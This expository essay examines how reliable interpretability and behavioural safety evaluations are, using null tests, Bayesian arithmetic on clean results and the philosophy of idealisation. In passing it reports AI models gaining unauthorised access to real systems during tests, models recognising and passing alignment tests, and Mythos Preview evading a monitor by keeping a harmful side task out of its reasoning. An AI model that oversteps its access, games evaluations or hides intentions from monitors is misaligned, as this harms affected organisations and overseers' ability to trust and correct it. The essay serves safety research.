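METR's doubt about the methods also makes a favourable result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that an assessment would find the risk low 95 per cent of the time if it were low, and 60 per cent of the time if it were high. A finding of low risk would then reduce the chance of a high risk only to about 7 per cent. Anyone who treats that finding as proof of safety is more confident than the evidence justifies, even if the finding is correct.

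### Incidents found afterwards

Events in the summer of 2026 showed how much monitoring can miss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet.

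Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and described them publicly in July. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. They contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

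In these cases, the models did harm while they believed that nothing was real. A model that takes more risks when it believes it is being tested is dangerous if it is wrong. Most work on test awareness addresses the opposite danger, that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to point out that it may be in a test, but advise it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

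The searches also came long after the events. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and investigators likewise pieced together what happened only afterwards. Such reconstructions can help prevent the next incident, but Wiener warned that this kind of understanding could come too late. To stop an incident in progress, a reading of the model's internals would have to trigger an alarm while the model was acting, and someone would have to respond in time.

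### Nanda's case for several imperfect safeguards

Shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, Neel Nanda argued that people should not expect interpretability to detect deceptive AI reliably. He was responding to a common argument that he had once believed. According to this argument, developers must look inside a deceptive AI because it can say whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes would be much harder. Some people go further and claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, though Nanda acknowledged that Amodei did not claim this.

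Nanda thinks people who make this argument recognise that tests of behaviour are deeply flawed but wrongly assume that interpretability is not. The tools for reading a model all make errors, and superposition makes the readings harder to interpret. Above all, it is very hard to prove that something is absent. Researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent to be sure.

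He concluded that neither approach is likely to provide highly reliable protection against a superintelligence, meaning something like a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He was less pessimistic about the powerful systems that will come before it, and recommended combining many imperfect safeguards for them. Developers could have another AI read a model's written reasoning, question several copies separately and compare their answers, or create situations that tempt a model to reveal its aims. They could also edit a model's reasoning so that it appears to have concluded it is not being tested. Interpretability would add a different kind of evidence.

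Combining safeguards works best if they fail for different reasons. If each of three safeguards misses a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all three will miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they fail for the same reason, that figure can be as high as 20 per cent. Test awareness could cause such a shared failure, because a model that recognises tests may pass every behavioural test. An internal reading might reveal that the model recognises a test even if it does not say so, which is a good reason to include one, but it will not necessarily reveal what the model would do outside a test.

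One objection is that Nanda underrates interpretability because researchers have mostly compared it with behavioural methods on models built for experiments. Much more effort goes into making commercial models sound friendly and honest than goes into experimental ones. A commercial model's words may therefore be a poorer guide to its aims, which would make its internals relatively more useful. Nanda accepted the point in principle and said he was looking for behavioural methods that would still work on models made to sound this way.

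In another reply, a critic suggested that researchers who understood 99.9 per cent of a model would not need to prove that the rest contained no deception, because they could leave it out and run only the part they understood. But at the time, explanations accounted for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had studied. Nanda added that a model rebuilt from the understood part might still carry over things that nobody had noticed.

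Others agreed with him about interpretability but thought he put too much faith in reading a model's written reasoning. They expected the most dangerous systems to reason in ways people cannot observe, and preferred safeguards that limit what an AI can do. The later results from Mythos Preview support part of this objection. In SHADE-Arena, earlier models with more room to think usually mentioned the harmful side task in their reasoning, and the monitor caught them. Mythos Preview avoided detection more often because it kept its written reasoning on the main task.

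## Tests for telling useful partial understanding from false comfort

A reassuring reading of a model's internals, like some of those in Anthropic's safety case, is evidence of safety only if an unsafe model would probably have produced a different reading. Researchers have proposed several tests for whether a reading meets this condition.

### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous fault, and a company's test wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound models. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The test clears 810 of the sound models, along with any faulty ones it misses.

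| Faults caught | Faulty models cleared | Sound models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 | 810 | 25/835 = 3% |
| 20% | 80 | 810 | 80/890 = 9% |
| 10% | 90 | 810 | 90/900 = 10% |

In general, if p is the chance of a fault before the test, s the share of faults the test catches and f the share of sound models it flags, then

chance of a fault after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

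In the last row, the test flags faulty and sound models equally often, so a clean result leaves the chance that a model is faulty unchanged at 10 per cent. A test that caught half of all faulty models would be just as useless if it also flagged half of all sound ones.

The calculation can also measure false comfort. If a company believes its test catches 75 per cent of faults when it really catches 20 per cent, it will estimate the remaining risk at 3 per cent instead of 9. A clean result will not reveal the mistake. Developers can measure s only on faults they already know about, such as planted goals, and the results may not carry over to natural faults. They can also ruin a good test by retraining every flagged model until it passes. If the retraining only hides the faults, all 1,000 models will pass, though 100 are still faulty.

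### Null tests

The faults that a method misses are hard to count, but researchers can check whether its output depends on what the model has learned. In a null test, they apply the method where there is nothing to find, such as a network with random weights. If the result looks the same as it did for the trained network, the trained network's result was not evidence about anything it had learned.

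Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this with the heat maps used to explain image classifiers. The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a network that only computed w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient would be (w₁, w₂), so different weights would give a different map. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant, sets negative values to zero as it calculates the gradient backwards through the layers, which produces cleaner pictures.

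Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first, and made new maps after each step. The plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. The team also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers and had to guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The team points out that if an explanation of a CT scan stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random, it cannot explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

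The failed maps were convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any network or training. A person who sees a bird's outline lit up naturally assumes that the network recognised the bird. Two other methods misled more subtly because they in effect multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, so a black background stays blank whatever the weights are, and the object's shape remains visible. After randomisation, these maps still looked like the bird, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer had disappeared.

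In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of pictures could explain some of these failures. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, a correct map highlights the digit, but so does a map from a random network, because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both objects when applied to a random one.

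So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least on some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method cannot explain a model if its output does not depend on that model. But they object that a method may fail a null test because of the task, and that passing one proves little. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed their version of the test, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

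The same problem appears in language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. As a control, the team fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of every word.

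They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. Another language model described each feature and used the description to judge which words in a text would activate it. Researchers often use scores for these judgments to show that features are interpretable. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the trained version did better.

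Even in a random network, an autoencoder can correctly find a feature for a particular word, because text has a structure of its own and random weights may preserve much of it. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, even in later layers. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they were more abstract. The autoencoders had apparently found something the trained networks had learned, but the usual score did not reflect it.

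A different null test keeps the trained model and randomises part of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature a direction in the model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third version, they let the decoder's directions move only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. If high scores meant an autoencoder had found the model's real features, these restricted versions should have done much worse.

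| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting chosen concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Good scores on these four measures are therefore not enough to show that the features belong to the model. The result does not mean that ordinary autoencoders find nothing, since the restricted ones could still learn a good deal, especially in the third version.

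*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 null test in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for how many it tested. If each of 10,000 spots has a one in 1,000 probability of passing by chance, about ten will pass even when there is no brain activity to detect.

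The paper reports a similar result from BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Parts of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Allowing for the number of comparisons gets rid of the correlations. For probes, the paper recommends a stricter comparison, between the trained network and many random ones:

p-value = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

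With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On the film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT were much more accurate than guessing, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish the probes on any layer from probes on random networks. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers.

Another probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, which people have taken as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The embeddings accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation before any layer had processed them. The last layers clearly beat their random counterparts, so the model builds some geographical structure, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

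### Comparison with simpler methods

A method can pass a null test and still reveal nothing that people could not have learned with less effort. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect users who intend harm. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and then tried them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind, including unfamiliar jailbreaks and innocent requests that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

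A plain probe trained directly on the activations was almost perfect on both the training prompts and the unfamiliar ones. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the plain probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected detectors built from a few features to do best on those prompts, because detectors based on a few meaningful concepts should be less affected by accidents in the training data. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

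The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as brackets at the end. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study, reports that simple methods find such flaws about as well. After this and other disappointing results, Smith and colleagues made autoencoder research a lower priority, but kept the tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

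Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, thought the experiment tested the wrong thing. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts, a detector restricted to a few of those concepts might not work better on new prompts. Marks added that a probe used only as a detector explains nothing, so its success is evidence against interpretability in general for this task, not against autoencoders in particular. Another participant in the discussion suggested that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A feature that accurately captured the model's concept would then perform worse than a probe trained on the labels.

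A member of the team replied that the decision rested on several failures, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods. This is a fair reason to work on them less. But the comparison measures whether an explanation is useful for a task, not whether it is true, and a plain probe can be trained only with labelled examples.

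For some faults, nobody can collect examples that reveal the fault. Marks describes one AI that tells people what it thinks is correct and another that tells them what they think is correct. If people can label only the cases where they know the answer, the two AIs behave identically in every labeled case. Marks expects interpretability to be most valuable for these problems. Marks also thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions of it should be useful already.

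In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now works on "proxy tasks", measurable problems in current models that stand in for safety problems in future ones, and tries the simplest method first.

The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction for test recognition from its activations, and the model then misbehaved in about 8 per cent of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it. The researchers understood very little of the rest of the model. Google DeepMind concludes that partial understanding was enough, though it acknowledges that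 it is hard to verify in such experiments whether an intervention revealed a behaviour or caused it.

Critics replied that the field was giving up too much. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, still aims at full understanding and argues that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simpler and more faithful accounts of circuits. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability by its scores against other, cheaper methods, the work that survives will be whatever raised the score, whether or not anyone understood more. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that full understanding might one day provide a guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, whereas the pragmatic approach may only strengthen existing methods.

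The worry about scores is justified, and Google DeepMind shares it. A lie detector that only noticed when a model wrote "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. But a claim to understand a network also has to face a test it could fail, or nobody can distinguish it from a plausible story. The two sides are closer than they sound. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* finds something missing in both positions, but credits the pragmatic one with recognising that research has to be checked against actual behaviour. A proxy task can also be a test of understanding, such as finding a planted goal or predicting what a model will do.

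### Predictions and deliberate changes

It is easy to fit an explanation to behaviour already observed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore make falsifiability part of their definition of the field, so an explanation must include claims that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if a model's refusals all depend on one direction in its activations, the model should comply with harmful requests when researchers remove that direction.

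*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a measure of whether an explanation helps people to make such predictions:

usefulness = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

If people correctly predict a model's answer 60 per cent of the time without an explanation and 75 per cent of the time with it, the explanation's usefulness is 15 percentage points. An explanation can feel illuminating to people without improving their predictions. In the experiments on doctors, explanations raised trust more consistently than accuracy.

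A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if rival explanations predict the same thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a small network whose input is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. One researcher sets B to 0, finds that the output still matches the input, and concludes that A produces the output. Another sets A to 0 and concludes that B does. The two explanations are equally simple, and both perfectly predict the network's output when neither component is altered.

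A different experiment shows that neither explanation is complete. If someone gives the network the input 0 but forces A to 1, the output becomes 1, which should not happen if only B matters. Forcing B to 1 refutes the other explanation in the same way. In a real model, someone who believed that only A produced a harmful behaviour would remove A and find that the behaviour continued. Researchers have seen components in language models compensate for one another like this, and call it the hydra effect. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which experiment will separate the rival explanations.

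The review recommends testing whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, whether it is sufficient on its own, and whether changing it leaves other behaviours unchanged. It also recommends making the same changes to randomly chosen components, because enough damage anywhere in a model can stop almost any behaviour. Researchers should also try changes in both directions. Suppressing Anthropic's feature for "unsafe and risky code" would have seemed to confirm its label if tested alone, but strongly amplifying the feature had the same effect.

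### What the explanation leaves out

Researchers often report how much of a model they have explained as a percentage, which can be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. As in real models, some features were much more common than others. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones.

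Real models may not store their features this way, so the percentages may not apply to them. The underlying problem probably still applies, because common features account for most of the variation. Developers have the most reason to worry about rare features, since a common fault is likely to show up in ordinary use.

Another popular measure replaces a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and calculates how much of the model's performance survives:

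share recovered = (loss without the activations − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the activations − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 2, removing the activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with the reconstruction raises it to only 2.4. The share recovered is 7.6/8, or 95 per cent. Yet the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next word has fallen by a third, from 13.5 to 9.1 per cent. The reconstruction scores well mainly because removing the activations does so much damage.

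A useful report therefore states what is missing and where. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting how badly even the best explanation fits and listing every explanation that fits equally well. After the first experiments on the network with two components, the right report would have been "either A or B is enough". *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that researchers should repeat their analysis with different random starting values and report which findings changed. Compact proofs are the strictest about gaps, because everything they leave unexplained weakens the guarantee.

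Such a report would also help developers to guard against causes they cannot rule out, as aviation engineers do.

### Whether the answer could change a decision

An explanation of a model can be true and well tested but irrelevant to the decision people have to make. For example, knowing how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects will not help anyone decide whether to release it.

A test is relevant to a decision if its result could change that decision. Suppose, using the earlier figures, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous fault, and the company will release it only if that chance is below 5 per cent. Without a test, the company will hold the model back. A test that catches 75 per cent of faults could change this, because a clean result lowers the chance to 3 per cent. If the test catches only 20 per cent of faults, a clean result lowers the chance to 9 per cent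 and a flag raises it to 18 per cent, so the company should hold the model back either way.

If the limit were 15 per cent, the same weak test would be worth having, because the company would release the model by default but hold it back if the test flagged a problem. Weak evidence can be enough to justify raising an alarm even when it is not enough to justify dismissing one. But even an accurate test protects nobody if the company would release the model whatever the result.

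The rule about asthma in the pneumonia records met this standard, because it changed what the researchers did with their neural network.

### Can a false account give understanding?

Every explanation in these tests simplifies the system it describes, so it is false if taken literally. Rudin relies on this when she argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Philosophers of science have faced the same problem, because successful theories contain many statements that nobody believes are literally true.

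In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin argues that a false statement can contribute to understanding if its inaccuracy does not matter for the purpose at hand and it draws attention to the things that do matter. She calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another, which is true of no real gas. The law still explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises by about 7 per cent when the gas warms from 20°C to 40°C, because the size and attraction of the molecules hardly matter under those conditions.

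Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics argue that a simple program that imitates a black box works differently from it, and so can only rationalise its outputs. Fleisher answers that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, but still give people genuine understanding of it. Misrepresentation alone is therefore not a reason to reject an explanation.

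The ideal gas law is a useful idealisation, and physicists know where it fails. It breaks down at high pressures and near the temperature at which a gas turns to liquid, and better equations show by how much. A doctor looking at a heat map doesn't know where it fails or by how much. A network trained against an explanation method may also learn to produce reassuring explanations, whereas a gas doesn't change in response to the equation that describes it. An idealisation is safe to rely on when somebody has found its limits, and null tests and deliberate changes are ways of finding them.

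*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view, on which no single explanation of a network is correct for every purpose. Once people have chosen a purpose, though, how well an explanation serves it is a matter of fact. A realist might object that a network runs one particular algorithm and that any other account of it is mistaken. The paper replies that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, and that researchers' evidence often fits several.

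In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offer a way to trust a system without understanding it. They are responding to a problem Humphreys described, that nobody can follow all the steps of a computer simulation. They borrow from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They accept four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable: checks of the program and its results, tests of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, a record of past successes and failures, and the knowledge of experts.

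London's defence of aspirin is similar, and it is good enough for many uses of AI. But it is harder to apply to a language model than to a simulation, because nobody has written down what a language model is supposed to compute. With a simulation, scientists write down the equations it has to solve, so they can check whether the program solves them.

A good record is also limited evidence of reliability. A million independent trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. If people use the system a billion times, it could still fail 3,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the later uses. A process is reliable only for some kind of task under some conditions, and philosophers have never agreed on how to decide which kind a new case belongs to. If a model can recognise tests, the assumption is even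 less secure, because the model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

To judge whether a system will keep performing well, people need to know something about why it has performed well so far. The pneumonia network's accuracy on patients with asthma, for example, depended on those patients receiving intensive care, which they would have lost if the network had been used.
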